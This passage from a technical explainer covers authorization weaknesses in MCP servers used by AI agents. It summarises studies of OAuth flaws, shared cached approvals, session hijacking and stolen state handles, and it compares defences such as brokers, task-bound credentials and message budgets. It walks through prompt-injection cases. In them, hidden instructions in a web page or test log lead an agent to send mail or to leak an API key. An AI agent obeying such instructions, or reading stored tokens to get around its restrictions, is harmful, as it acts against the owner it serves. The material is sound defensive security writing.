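| Return address not checked strictly at login | 28 |
| Authorization server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the MCP login but not the login to the service behind it | 12 |
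| Attacker can alter a return address hidden in the login to the service behind | 7 |
| One-time code works more than once | 6 |
| Value that ties the response to the request is missing or predictable | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although these rows add up to 335. The difference doesn't affect the main result, but the way they chose the servers does. The most common flaw concerns dynamic registration, which all 119 servers offered, so the study can't show how often servers that rely on pre-registration or metadata documents have flaws. The 119 are also just 5% of the OAuth servers found.

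The flaws also differ in severity. An attacker exploiting open registration still has to persuade the user to approve a login. The researchers confirmed the weaknesses using only their own accounts. Nine flaws received CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration.

In one published case, a server accepted an attacker's return address and also allowed logins without PKCE. A strict check of the return address would have stopped the attack. Zhou and colleagues argue that the missing PKCE made the stolen code usable, but requiring PKCE would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker wrote the login link and could have included their own challenge.

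*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026) drew on eleven sources, including package registries and certificate logs. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July, then used an automated tool to test the behaviour of 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so that figure is not the rate of "unauthenticated servers", although Padilla calls it that at one point. The selection also pushes the figure up, because servers that answered the first request with an authentication error were not tested, and servers with a working OAuth login were more likely to drop out this way. In the scan of 21 July, the only one for which he reports the number, 106 of 464 servers let callers use tools without any credential.

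The two studies look quite different when the same question is put to both:

| Share of servers | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Without any credential check | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |
| Without OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

The servers Padilla studied were less likely to be completely open than those Zhou and colleagues studied, although his headline figure is more than twice theirs. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all public servers. Search engines and registries miss servers behind company firewalls, and the set of servers changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's 21 July scan, 193 were gone three days later. He also worked alone, so nobody else checked the flaws he confirmed manually.

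Both studies predate revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol. The previous revision, 2025-11-25, already recommended metadata documents but did not require authorization, so a server without authorization could still comply.

Neither study counted servers that are reachable only on one machine. An internet scan would miss both the file service and the mail service. Padilla acknowledges that most MCP servers may be local. The number of local servers that check their callers is unknown.

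## When several agents share one authorized service

A survey of source code can include local servers, which internet scans miss. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers for a flaw they call caller identity confusion. A service with this flaw obtains authorization once, stores it, and then serves every later caller under it. This can happen even in a service whose login works correctly.

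### How one approval covers both agents

Suppose the mail service, unlike in the earlier examples, gives its clients no tokens. The owner wants the coding agent to mail test reports but doesn't want the browsing agent to send any mail.

1. The coding agent calls `send_mail` for the first time. The service has no login at the mail provider yet, so it opens a browser window, where the owner logs in and approves.
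2. The service saves the provider's token in a file and sends the report.
3. The next day, the browsing agent reads a page with hidden instructions and calls `send_mail`.
4. The service finds the saved token and sends the message without asking the owner. The mail provider receives an ordinary request under the owner's login.

The owner meant to approve the coding agent, but any program that can reach the mail service's port, including the housemate's, can now use that approval. The mail service has become a confused deputy, because the attacker can use its authority without stealing a credential or bypassing a check.

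### Three ways to handle an approval

Huang and colleagues distinguish three designs. Some servers check nothing and run every call they receive. Others check once and keep the result for the whole server:

```
logged_in = false

on tools/call(request):
    if not logged_in:
        ask the owner to log in            # stop if the owner refuses
        logged_in = true
    run(request.tool, request.arguments)
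```

The third design keeps a separate approval for each caller:

```
approved = {}    # for each caller, the tools the owner has approved

on tools/call(request):
    caller = verify(request.credential)    # stop if missing or invalid
    if request.tool not in approved[caller]:
        ask the owner about this caller and this tool    # stop if refused
        add request.tool to approved[caller]
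    run(request.tool, request.arguments)
```

Both versions can use the same login at the mail provider. In the first, the coding agent's approval sets `logged_in` for every agent. In the second, the browsing agent has its own entry, which stays empty until the owner approves something for it. The second version also records approvals separately for each tool, so permission to search the mailbox doesn't include permission to send from it.

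Huang and colleagues attribute the flaw to the developers of individual servers, because MCP doesn't specify how widely a stored approval should apply. But the third design works only if `verify` can reliably identify the caller, and MCP provides little support for that in local services.

### How the analysis tool finds the flaw

Searching a server's code for a login function isn't enough, since the server may have one and still not use it before a sensitive operation. The researchers' tool, MCPAuthChecker, therefore follows each call through the code:

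1. It finds the server's tools with CodeQL, a language for querying source code. Developers register tools in many different ways, sometimes only while the server is running, so it looks for the places where a `tools/call` request starts to execute.
2. It follows the function calls from there to operations that run commands, open files, use the network or control a device.
3. It looks for authorization checks along each path. It records what kind of credential they use, whether they run once or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.
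4. If a path contains a check but the code doesn't settle whether the check limits each call, the tool starts the server and sends the call through a proxy. If the operation succeeds without a login prompt or an error, the stored approval was sufficient.

The paper doesn't give the number of servers that went through step 4. According to its ethics statement, the researchers used no real credentials and derived all their findings from the code. The results are therefore best understood as a count of risky code patterns, most of which nobody has tried to exploit.

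The researchers measured MCPAuthChecker's accuracy by checking 100 projects by hand, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. It found 94% of the tools in the Python projects and all of the tools in the JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It missed 7.7% of the authorization logic in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. Missed checks make safe servers look vulnerable, while false detections make vulnerable servers look safe. The paper gives no error rate for the hardest judgement, which is whether a check distinguishes one caller from another.

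### What the survey found

The tool classified 2,846 of the 6,137 servers (46.4%) as vulnerable. Adding up the paper's figures for each category of server gives this breakdown:

| Authorization in the code | Servers |
|---|---|
| Correct on every call | 2,554 |
| None | 1,279 |
| Checked once, then reused | 242 |
| Checked while running, but only partly or from stored state | 1,639 |

The last three rows add up to more than 2,846, presumably because some servers have tools of more than one kind. The secure and vulnerable servers total 5,400, and the paper doesn't account for the other 737. Excluding those 737 servers, the vulnerable share would be 52.7%.

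A single approval cached for the whole server, as in the mail example, is the least common vulnerable pattern. The paper's abstract states that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization, but these figures don't support that. Even if every server in the last row relied on persistent authorization, the total would be at most 1,881, less than a third of the sample.

Among the classified servers, 35% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. The more popular group contains only about 66 servers, so the difference may be due to chance.

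The flaw matters only if a second caller can reach the server. The laptop's file service has no login, but it receives messages only through the coding agent's pipe. MCPAuthChecker might well still classify it as vulnerable, because the checker handles stdio and HTTP servers alike. The survey doesn't show how many of the 2,846 servers are also limited to a single caller.

A smaller study in the same paper is more informative about actual attacks. The researchers examined 87 open-source MCP projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found that 8 had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Two of the eight projects already had CVE numbers for their flaws, a third had released a fix, and disclosure was under way for the other five. This rate, about 9%, is much lower than 46.4%, but it covers only the most severe kind of outcome.

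The paper's case studies include a Git server that passes a caller's arguments to the `git` program without authenticating the caller. Because Git can start other programs, a caller could use it to run arbitrary commands. Other servers let any caller move the mouse, type or take screenshots. The closest match to the mail service is a Slack server, which logs in once at startup and uses that login for every call. An attacker could read and post messages through it, and the attacker's posts would appear under the legitimate account.

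### Grafana's stored account

Grafana, a widely used product that displays an organisation's monitoring data, had the same problem. Its MCP server gives agents access to that data through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026), research for the security firm Pillar Security, describes how a caller without any credential could list the server's tools and use them. The server required a session ID but checked only its format, so the caller could make one up. The server then sent the caller's request to Grafana with its own service-account token.

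Grafana received the report on 2 August 2026 and released version 1.1.0 on 10 August. Administrators can now require a bearer token from callers, but the setting is optional. The new version also logs an error if a server without authentication listens on a non-loopback address. Grafana regarded the token setting as a security improvement and did not consider the missing login a vulnerability.

The token blocks callers who don't have it, but if an administrator gives the same token to two agents, the server still can't tell them apart. The token also wouldn't have fixed a second flaw Fogel found, CVE-2026-19516, which let callers make the server send requests to internal systems they couldn't reach themselves. Grafana fixed that flaw separately.

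### Names that callers choose

Nothing verifies the client name in a request, so a service can't rely on it to distinguish agents, even though that would be the simplest method. Under revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, the name is meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. Clients also don't have to send it. The official TypeScript kit accepts requests without it, according to the protocol's developer guide, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

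Huang and colleagues propose a fix whose sample code creates a session when a client sends an `initialize` request and refuses tool calls on any connection without one. Before creating the session, the code compares the client's name with a client ID stored next to the token. But the client supplies the name, and OAuth client IDs aren't secret, so the browsing agent could send the coding agent's name and receive a session.

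The sample code also won't work under revision 2026-07-28, which removed `initialize` a few months after the paper appeared. That revision forbids servers from inferring a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection, so a compliant server needs evidence of the caller's identity with every request.

### Subagents behind one credential

Even a verified credential may cover several agents. A coding agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model conversations with their own instructions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that subagents in Claude Code work within a single session and that the built-in ones inherit the main conversation's permission rules. Users can restrict the tools and MCP servers available to each subagent they define. By contrast, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Subagent MCP Toolset Control Request*, custom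 subagents in the code editor Cursor at that time inherited all of the main agent's MCP tools, and the only restriction was to block MCP entirely.

The client enforces these restrictions. If every subagent uses the coding agent's token, the mail service can't restrict a single subagent or record which one sent a message. A subagent that can run shell commands might also read the token from a file and contact the mail service directly, bypassing the restrictions.

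Agent frameworks don't usually limit a subagent's authority by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no such default limit in any of them. The MCP specification does better because it restricts each token to one server, but it has no way to narrow a token when one agent delegates work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, though they cite independent research that found a similar gap in LangGraph.

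### Identity passed through the model

A developer might add a `caller` argument to `send_mail` and expect the model to fill it in. The model would generate the value from the text in its context, which may include a hostile web page. An instruction on that page to write `coding-agent` could result in the mail service receiving a well-formed request with the wrong caller name.

Mistakes could also happen without an attack. Huang and colleagues point out that models are often stateless services run by another company, so a server can't rely on them to keep a user's identity from one call to the next. Ordinary code has to attach the identity after the model has chosen its tool and arguments.

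Research on this problem is sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, places only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. One of them proves that one unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

### One service process per agent

The owner could run a separate copy of the mail service for each agent. With stdio this happens automatically. Each copy can have its own login at the mail provider, and the browsing agent's login might be read-only. The service then needs no code to identify callers, since each copy has only one caller.

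The copies must not share stored credentials. If both run under the owner's account and look for the provider's token in the same file, the second copy will find the first one's token, and the browsing agent will again be able to send mail. Copies that listen on loopback must also require callers to log in.

When each agent runs its own copy of each service, the overhead grows with the number of agents and services. Five agents that each use eight services need 40 processes, and the owner may have to approve, renew and revoke 40 logins. Separate copies also can't easily share drafts or control a device that accepts only one connection.

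This remedy doesn't work well for subagents. The Model Context Protocol advises clients not to start a new stdio process for every task or conversation, so a client's subagents will usually share one copy of the service.

### One credential per agent

The mail service could instead run as a single process and give each agent a different token, as in the earlier examples. It would look up the token on every call and apply that agent's permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff between agents. A request from another agent doesn't prove that the owner approved the action.

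Sharing one service requires less memory than running separate processes, but it is more work for the service's developer, who has to issue tokens, store permissions, revoke access and check permissions in every tool. One forgotten check can expose the whole mailbox, because the service still holds the owner's full login. The owner also has to approve each agent separately and keep the tokens apart, which is difficult if the agents run under the same account.

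The mail provider's logs will still show only the owner unless the provider also learns which agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. These would let the provider set limits for each agent, but only if it supports them.

### A broker between agents and services

A broker is a separate program that identifies the agents on behalf of several services. On the laptop, it could work like this:

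1. The browsing agent connects to the broker and authenticates with its own credential.
2. The broker checks whether this agent may call `send_mail`.
3. If so, the broker removes any identity that the agent wrote into the request, adds the verified one and forwards the request.
4. The mail service accepts requests only from the broker, so an agent can't avoid the check by connecting directly.

The broker can also keep the service's credentials and carry out the operation itself. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called MiniScope does this so that agents never receive a reusable credential.

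Companies have a related problem when users share a service account. Gurnani's *Multi-User MCP in Production* describes comments that appeared under the wrong name and users who saw data their own accounts couldn't open. Envoy AI Gateway, the software he writes about, can forward each user's identity to the service. That wouldn't separate the two agents on the laptop, because both act for the same user.

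A broker can give subagents narrower credentials than their parent has. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, a trusted component holds every agent's private key and signs on its behalf. A subagent can receive a subset of its parent's permissions, and revoking the parent's credential also revokes its subagents' credentials. Someone still has to decide which permissions each subagent needs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the parent may choose a subagent's task at runtime, so roles a developer defined in advance may not fit.

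Checking each call with a broker is unlikely to slow agents much. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built took about 2.6 microseconds to authorize a call on a laptop, far less than a model needs to produce one. They also simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent with its parent's token could perform all 8,100, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. The difference is this large mostly because the simulated tasks were small.

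Their broker resisted 11 attacks on its design, but a stolen token still worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. On this laptop, a malicious package running under the coding agent's account could probably do that. The broker therefore needs to identify each agent by something other programs can't copy. The most practical option is to give each agent a separate user account, because the kernel can tell the broker which account a caller is running under.

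The main drawback is that every service now depends on one more program. If the broker fails, no agent can send mail, and an attacker who takes it over may gain access to every service behind it, as the flaws in LiteLLM showed. Someone also has to write its rules and make sure that no service still accepts direct connections.

Two agents sharing one mail service probably don't need a broker. Separate tokens would be enough if each agent also ran under its own account and couldn't read the other's files. A broker becomes worthwhile when many services would otherwise each need their own list of agents and permissions.

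## Binding a session to one caller and one task

Separate tokens let the mail service distinguish the coding agent from the browsing agent on each call. But mailing the test report takes three calls, and the service has to link them and keep other callers out. MCP offered a session ID for this up to revision 2025-11-25.

### How MCP sessions worked

Session IDs were optional, and only servers that used HTTP could issue them. The Model Context Protocol's transport rules for revision 2025-11-25 describe the life of a session:

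1. The server could put an ID in the `MCP-Session-Id` header of its reply to `initialize`, and could then reject later requests without the ID.
2. The client could also open a stream on which the server sent messages of its own, such as a notice that its list of tools had changed. If the stream broke, the client could reconnect, state which event it had received last and collect the ones it had missed.
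3. The client could end the session with a DELETE request. The server could also end it at any time, and the client then had to start a new one.

The session ID was meant to be unique and hard to guess, not to replace a token. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance for the same revision prohibits servers from using sessions for authentication and requires servers that implement authorization to verify every request.

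### What an attacker could do with a session ID

Some servers checked the token only at the start, which made impersonation simple:

1. The coding agent presents its token to the mail service and receives a session ID.
2. An attacker obtains the ID, for instance from a log file.
3. The attacker calls `send_mail` with the ID and no token.
4. The service recognises the session and sends the message as if the coding agent had asked.

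A second attack put messages into the victim's session. It worked against services that ran on several servers with a shared queue of outgoing messages:

1. The victim's client connects to server A and receives a session ID.
2. The attacker sends a malicious request with the same ID to server B.
3. Server B puts the resulting message in the shared queue under that ID.
4. Server A finds the message and delivers it to the victim's client, which may act on it.

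The message might contain text that the victim's model takes as instructions. It might also announce a change to the list of tools, leaving the client with tools its user didn't know about. The guidance recommends storing session data under a key such as `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token, so that an attacker who has only the session ID can't reach another user's data.

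An attacker can get a valid session ID without stealing it if the server reuses IDs. JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) describes a server library that used a memory address as the session ID. Programs reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record their IDs and wait for the server to give one of them to a legitimate client. The attacker could then make the server send malicious responses to that client. JFrog lists the flaw as CVE-2025-6515, with a severity score of 6.8 out of 10.

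### The Ruby kit's stolen streams

The official Ruby kit for MCP had a flaw that needed only one server and one stolen ID. NVD's *CVE-2026-33946 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an attacker could take over the victim's event stream and intercept everything on it. The researcher's original report, *GHSA-qvqr-5cv7-wh35*, explains how:

1. The victim's client starts a session and opens a stream. The kit stores the stream under the session ID.
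2. The attacker opens another stream with the same ID.
3. The kit doesn't check who is connecting. It has room for only one stream per session, so it replaces the victim's stream with the attacker's.
4. The attacker receives all later tool results, and the victim's client receives none.

Version 0.9.2 fixed this flaw. The Python kit already rejected a second stream for the same session, which protects a stream while it is open. But if the victim's connection dropped, an attacker with the session ID could probably reconnect first. Only checking who owns the session would prevent that, and the researcher found such a check in only two of the ten official kits (Go and C#).

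The Ruby kit still lacked this check after the first fix. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), until version 0.23.0 an attacker with a stolen session ID could call tools in the victim's session. OSV published that entry on 29 July 2026, one day after the date of the MCP revision that removed sessions.

### Why MCP removed sessions

The main argument for the change was about predictability rather than security. Alexander (2026) argues in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that the project adopted, that server developers couldn't predict what a session would correspond to. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, most desktop clients kept one from launch until they closed, and web clients typically started one for each page load. A mail service that kept a draft in the session might lose it before the next call, or share it among all the conversations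 in one window. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that when conversations share a session, instructions from one can influence another.

A session also gave its client only one of each thing, such as one shopping basket and one browser. Alexander describes several subagents shopping for one order, which need a shared basket but separate browsers. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but with separate sessions they can't fill the same basket.

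Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol removed the session ID, the `initialize` exchange and resumable streams. Each request is now self-contained and carries its own token if the server requires one. The server may still stream its reply, but the protocol limits that stream to the request that opened it. An attacker therefore has no session to join and no session ID under which to queue messages for someone else.

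Because streams can no longer be resumed, a client that loses its connection before the reply arrives must send the request again as a new one. The mail service may already have sent the report by then, so it needs its own way to detect the repeat. It could, for example, refuse to send the same draft twice.

*Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) converts a small server to the new MCP revision. The old version looked up each client's connection in a table of session IDs, without checking which user had sent the request. The new version has no such table and creates a new server object for every request. Older servers still work, however, and developers who need sessions for older clients have to run the old code alongside the new, so session hijacking remains a risk wherever the old code runs.

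### State handles and how attackers misuse them

MCP has no special message or format for the state handles that replaced session IDs. It treats a handle such as `draft_81c` as an ordinary string in a tool's result.

This makes state easy to resume, because the handle is part of the conversation. If the owner closes the coding agent and reopens the conversation the next day, the model can still find the draft. But Alexander warns that handles will also end up in chat logs, copied text and prompts for subagents. An attack on a careless service is then simple:

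1. The mail service creates a draft for the owner and returns `draft_81c`.
2. An attacker finds the handle in a log, or guesses it.
3. The attacker calls one of the service's tools with the handle as an argument.
4. The service doesn't check whose draft it is, and opens or changes it.

A handle that ends in three hexadecimal digits has only 4,096 possible endings. At 300 guesses per second, the rate in the earlier password example, a program could try them all in 14 seconds. A long random handle prevents guessing but doesn't protect the session once someone has copied the handle.

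The Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance prohibits servers with authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication. Alexander compares a handle to the address of a Google document. Someone who finds the address in a browser history can't necessarily open the document, because Google checks its permissions. A service without authentication can check only the handle, so the handle works as a bearer token. For those services, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

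### Storing state under the verified user

Suppose the housemate also starts using the mail service, with a separate mailbox and separate tokens. The service can keep the two users' drafts apart by storing each draft under the user and the handle together:

```
drafts = {}    # (user, handle) -> draft

on create_draft(request):
    user = verify(request.token)        # stop if missing or invalid
    handle = new_random_handle()
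    drafts[(user, handle)] = empty draft
    return handle

on send_draft(request):
    user = verify(request.token)        # stop if missing or invalid
    key = (user, request.arguments.handle)
    if key not in drafts:
        return "No such draft"
    send drafts[key] from this user's mailbox
```

The coding agent creates a draft and receives `draft_81c` (shortened here for readability). Three programs then try to send it:

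| Caller | User in the verified token | Key the service looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | owner | (owner, `draft_81c`) | Sends the draft |
| Housemate's agent | housemate | (housemate, `draft_81c`) | "No such draft" |
| Browsing agent | owner | (owner, `draft_81c`) | Sends the draft |

The housemate's agent has the right handle and a valid token, but they belong to different users. The service must read the user's name from the token, because if it took the name from an argument, the housemate's agent could write `owner`.

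The guidance suggests joining the user ID and handle into one string, `<user_id>:<handle>`. The example uses a pair of values as the key instead, because the joined string is ambiguous if user names can contain colons. A user called `ann` could then send the handle `work:draft_81c` and reach a draft that belongs to `ann:work`. A service that joins the values has to exclude the separator from user names.

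### Why this doesn't separate two agents of one user

In the last row of the table, the browsing agent can send the coding agent's draft because both tokens belong to the owner. The check works as intended, since it is meant only to protect users from each other.

The service could add the agent's name to the key, so that the draft is stored under the owner, the coding agent and the handle. Each agent would then need its own credential, and sharing would be harder. In Alexander's shopping example, the main agent deliberately passes the basket's handle to its subagents. If the key included the main agent's name, none of the subagents could access the basket with their own credentials.

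A key that includes the task would suit both cases. The subagents working on one order could share a basket, while the browsing agent, working on a different task, could not reach the coding agent's draft. The service would then need reliable evidence of which task a request belongs to.

### Unfinished calls that the client carries

Some calls can't finish until the user answers a question, such as when the mail service asks the owner to confirm a recipient. Under revision 2026-07-28, the server ends the call with a request for input and can attach a block of data called `requestState`. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the client repeats the call with the answer and this block, so any copy of the server can continue the work.

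Security researchers at Akamai, which sells protection for such services, point out that this leaves the client holding the state of an unfinished call. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn that an attacker could alter the block or guess an identifier and take over another user's workflow. The MCP specification tells developers to verify the block's integrity but doesn't prescribe a method.

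A common method is for the server to attach a code to the block, computed with a secret key that only the server has. The code should cover the user, the tool, its arguments and an expiry time as well as the block itself, so that an attacker can't move a valid block from one request to another. A client could still submit the same block twice and send two messages with one approval, so the server has to remember which blocks it has accepted.

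Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about the `_meta` field, where clients can attach information to a request. Nothing in the field is signed, so a client could falsely write `"authenticated": true` there, and a task identifier in the same field would be no more reliable.

### What a task-bound credential contains

A task-bound credential is a signed statement that permits one caller to perform certain actions for one task. MCP doesn't define such a credential. Its Tasks extension tracks long-running operations but doesn't limit what a token permits.

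Suppose the owner asks the coding agent to mail the test report to Dana, a colleague. A trusted program creates a task identifier and issues a credential with six fields. The coding agent creates the draft, attaches the report, and then makes the two requests in the table. Before the second request, it reads a test log containing hidden instructions to send the report elsewhere.

| Field | Value in the credential | Send to `dana@work.example` at 14:03 | Send to `eve@attacker.example` at 14:04 |
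|---|---|---|---|
| Caller key | The coding agent's public key | Signature is valid | Signature is valid |
| Service | The mail service | Matches | Matches |
| Permitted actions | Create a draft, attach `report.pdf`, send to `dana@work.example` | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Task identifier | `task-58` | Matches the draft's task | Matches the draft's task |
| Expiry | 14:10 | Still valid | Still valid |
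| Use count | At most 5 | Third use | Fourth use |
| Decision | | Allowed | Refused |

An ordinary token with permission to send mail would have allowed both requests. The other fields prevent different kinds of misuse. If the browsing agent copied the credential, it couldn't sign requests with the coding agent's private key, although it might be able to copy that key too if both agents run under the same user account. No one can use the credential after 14:10.

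The task identifier, like the caller's name, must not come from the model. The host's ordinary code should create it when the owner starts the job and attach the matching credential to each call. The mail service still has to trust the host to do this correctly.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar credential for payments. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which develops the system. The system's final credential permits one exact payment, once. It contains a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details, along with the credential's intended recipient, the session key and an expiry time. If an agent changes the payee, the hash no longer matches. The agent also has a session credential that lets it gather information and propose payments but not make them.

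Blackburn and colleagues also explain that requests can exceed a use count or spending limit if two arrive together and both read the same remaining balance before either reduces it. Their system therefore reserves the amount before issuing the credential. The mail service would likewise have to count a use before acting on the request.

This precision suits payments, which have few details to set in advance. It suits a job like "sort my invoices" less well, because the agent chooses each call after reading the result of the last one. The issuer must then either permit a wider range of actions or issue a new credential at each step.

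### Token exchange and transaction tokens

OAuth already has a standard way to get a more limited credential. Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The coding agent could use it to give a subagent access to the mail service:

1. The coding agent has a token that permits searching, drafting and sending. Its subagent only needs to search.
2. The coding agent sends its token to the authorization server and requests a new one that permits only searching. It can include a second token that identifies the subagent.
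3. The authorization server checks its policy and issues the new token, which can name both the owner and the subagent acting for the owner.
4. The subagent presents the new token to the mail service.

The standard defines how to make this request but leaves the decision to the authorization server. A server with a careless policy could issue a token as broad as the original, or broader.

Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group designed, protect a request as it passes between programs inside one organisation. Suppose a company's mail service uses one program to receive requests, another to scan attachments and a third to send messages. If they all forward the agent's original token, an attacker who controls the scanner can use that token for anything it permits.

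With transaction tokens, the first program exchanges the original token for a short-lived, signed token that describes this one request. It records a transaction identifier, the user, the purpose and fixed details such as the recipient. The other programs pass it on unchanged and compare it with the work they receive. The scanner can't change the recipient without invalidating the signature. The programs still have to authenticate each other because the token doesn't identify the program that presents it.

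A transaction token is useful only among programs that trust the same issuer. It could protect the steps inside the company's mail service, but the laptop's owner could not expect an outside mail provider to accept it.

### Delegation that can only narrow

A subagent should never have more authority than the agent that created it. If its credential is bound to a task, the credential must allow only actions that the parent's credential allows, and it must not expire later. The issuer can check this by comparing the two credentials before it signs the new one. Some token formats also let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The service then enforces every restriction in the token, and a subagent can't remove an earlier one without invalidating a signature.

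Use counts need a different rule because copying them can raise the total. If a parent agent with five uses creates two subagents and gives each of them five, neither exceeds the parent's limit, but together they can make ten uses. The parent has to divide its five uses between them, or the service has to deduct every use from one shared total.

Narrowing also achieves little if the first credential is very broad. The Model Context Protocol's guidance for revision 2025-11-25 lists wildcard permissions such as `full-access` among common mistakes and recommends starting with low-risk permissions, such as reading.

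### InterSAGE's session rights

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol in which two agents compute the rights for a session before they work together. Each agent has a signed credential that identifies it and lists the most it may ever do. The agent that receives the request can also have a policy for particular callers. The session's rights are the actions that appear in all three lists:

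S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

Here S_A and S_B are the two agents' maximum rights, S_policy is what the receiving agent's policy allows, and ∩ means the intersection of the sets. Suppose the coding agent asks a mail agent for help:

| Source of the limit | Search | Draft | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail agent's maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
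| Mail agent's policy for this caller | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Session | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If an administrator mistakenly changed the policy to permit everything, the session would gain the right to send mail but still could not delete it. Zou and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over systems that rely on a single policy, where the same mistake would permit every action.

The intersection also prevents a useful kind of delegation, where an agent asks another to do something it can't do itself, as people often do with specialists. If the coding agent has no right to delete mail, it can't get the mail agent to delete a message, even when the owner wants that. The owner would first have to give the coding agent that right, which conflicts with keeping its rights limited.

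InterSAGE enforces the narrowing of rights and expiry described above for subagents. It also limits the length of delegation chains, and revoking a parent's credential revokes those of all its descendants.

These guarantees depend on an honest central registry and on a protected component that holds each agent's private key. InterSAGE is a design without published measurements, and Zou and colleagues leave the detailed proofs for later papers. InterSAGE grants rights to a whole session, so if the coding agent used one session for two jobs, both jobs would have the same rights.

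### MAGIQ's message budgets

A list of permitted actions doesn't limit how often an agent uses them. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users limit how many messages their agents may send in a session. The system enforces the limit with a hash chain, a series of values in which each is the hash of the one before. Anyone who has one value can compute the next but can't feasibly recover the previous one.

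For a budget of three messages, the coding agent starts with a secret value s₀ and computes:

s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)

The owner's software signs s₃ and the number 3. The agent then reveals the chain from the end:

1. To open the session, the agent sends s₃, the signature and s₂. The recipient checks the signature and confirms that H(s₂) = s₃. This opening message already uses one unit of the budget.
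2. With its first request, the agent sends s₁. The recipient confirms that H(s₁) = s₂.
3. With its second request, the agent sends s₀. The recipient confirms that H(s₀) = s₁.
4. For a third request, the agent would need a value whose hash is s₀. It has none, and the recipient refuses.

A dishonest agent gains nothing by preparing a longer chain, in which s₀ is itself the hash of another value, because the owner signed the number 3 and the recipient keeps count. The full design includes each value's position, the session's identifier and the recipient's name in the hash, so the agent can't use the same chain in another session.

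An honest recipient could enforce a signed limit just by counting messages. The chain also gives the recipient evidence of how many messages the agent sent, because the recipient couldn't have produced the earlier values itself.

The recipient has its own chain for its replies, and the smaller of the two message budgets applies to both agents. If the coding agent's owner allows three messages and the other agent's owner allows five, the limit is three. This limit holds as long as at least one agent is honest. Each agent also has a time budget. If both agents are honest, the shorter budget applies, but if one is dishonest, only the honest agent's time limit is certain to hold. Time limits depend on a trusted clock.

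To prevent an agent from avoiding its message budget by opening more sessions, a central provider limits how many sessions one agent may open with another, and the user's software must sign every new chain. When an agent coordinates several others, the user can sign one value that covers all their chains. For example, ten sessions with chains of length three share a total budget of 30 messages.

The checks add little delay. Each message added about 0.03 milliseconds of computation on either side. With the two agents in Europe and Asia and the provider in the western United States, the protocol added 0.176 seconds per task. Avizheh and colleagues report that this was less than 0.8% of the model's running time for two tasks, but their measurements give about 1% for one of them. With a faster model, the share rose to 2.4%.

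MAGIQ assumes that the user's signing software is trustworthy and that hardware protects it. On the laptop, that software would have to be inaccessible to the agents. If a malicious package running as the owner could use it to sign new chains, the budget would limit very little.

### Permitted actions that don't serve the user

All these checks compare a request with something a person or program recorded earlier. A service can confirm that `send_mail` is on the list, that Dana is the permitted recipient and that two uses remain, but not that the message is what the owner wanted.

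Suppose the hidden instructions in the test log tell the coding agent to copy an API key into the report and send it to Dana, whose mailbox the attacker can read. The agent adds the key to `report.pdf` before attaching it. The request has the right caller key, service, action, recipient and task, and it arrives on time. InterSAGE would find the action among the session's rights, and MAGIQ would count one more message. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude such misuse from InterSAGE's scope because they consider it a failure of the model, not the protocol.

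Writing the purpose into a credential doesn't stop an agent from misusing it. A service can check that a request is labelled "send test report", but an agent misusing the credential will present the same label. The issuer could include a hash of the finished report so that the agent can't alter the report afterwards, but somebody would first have to decide that the report is safe to send.

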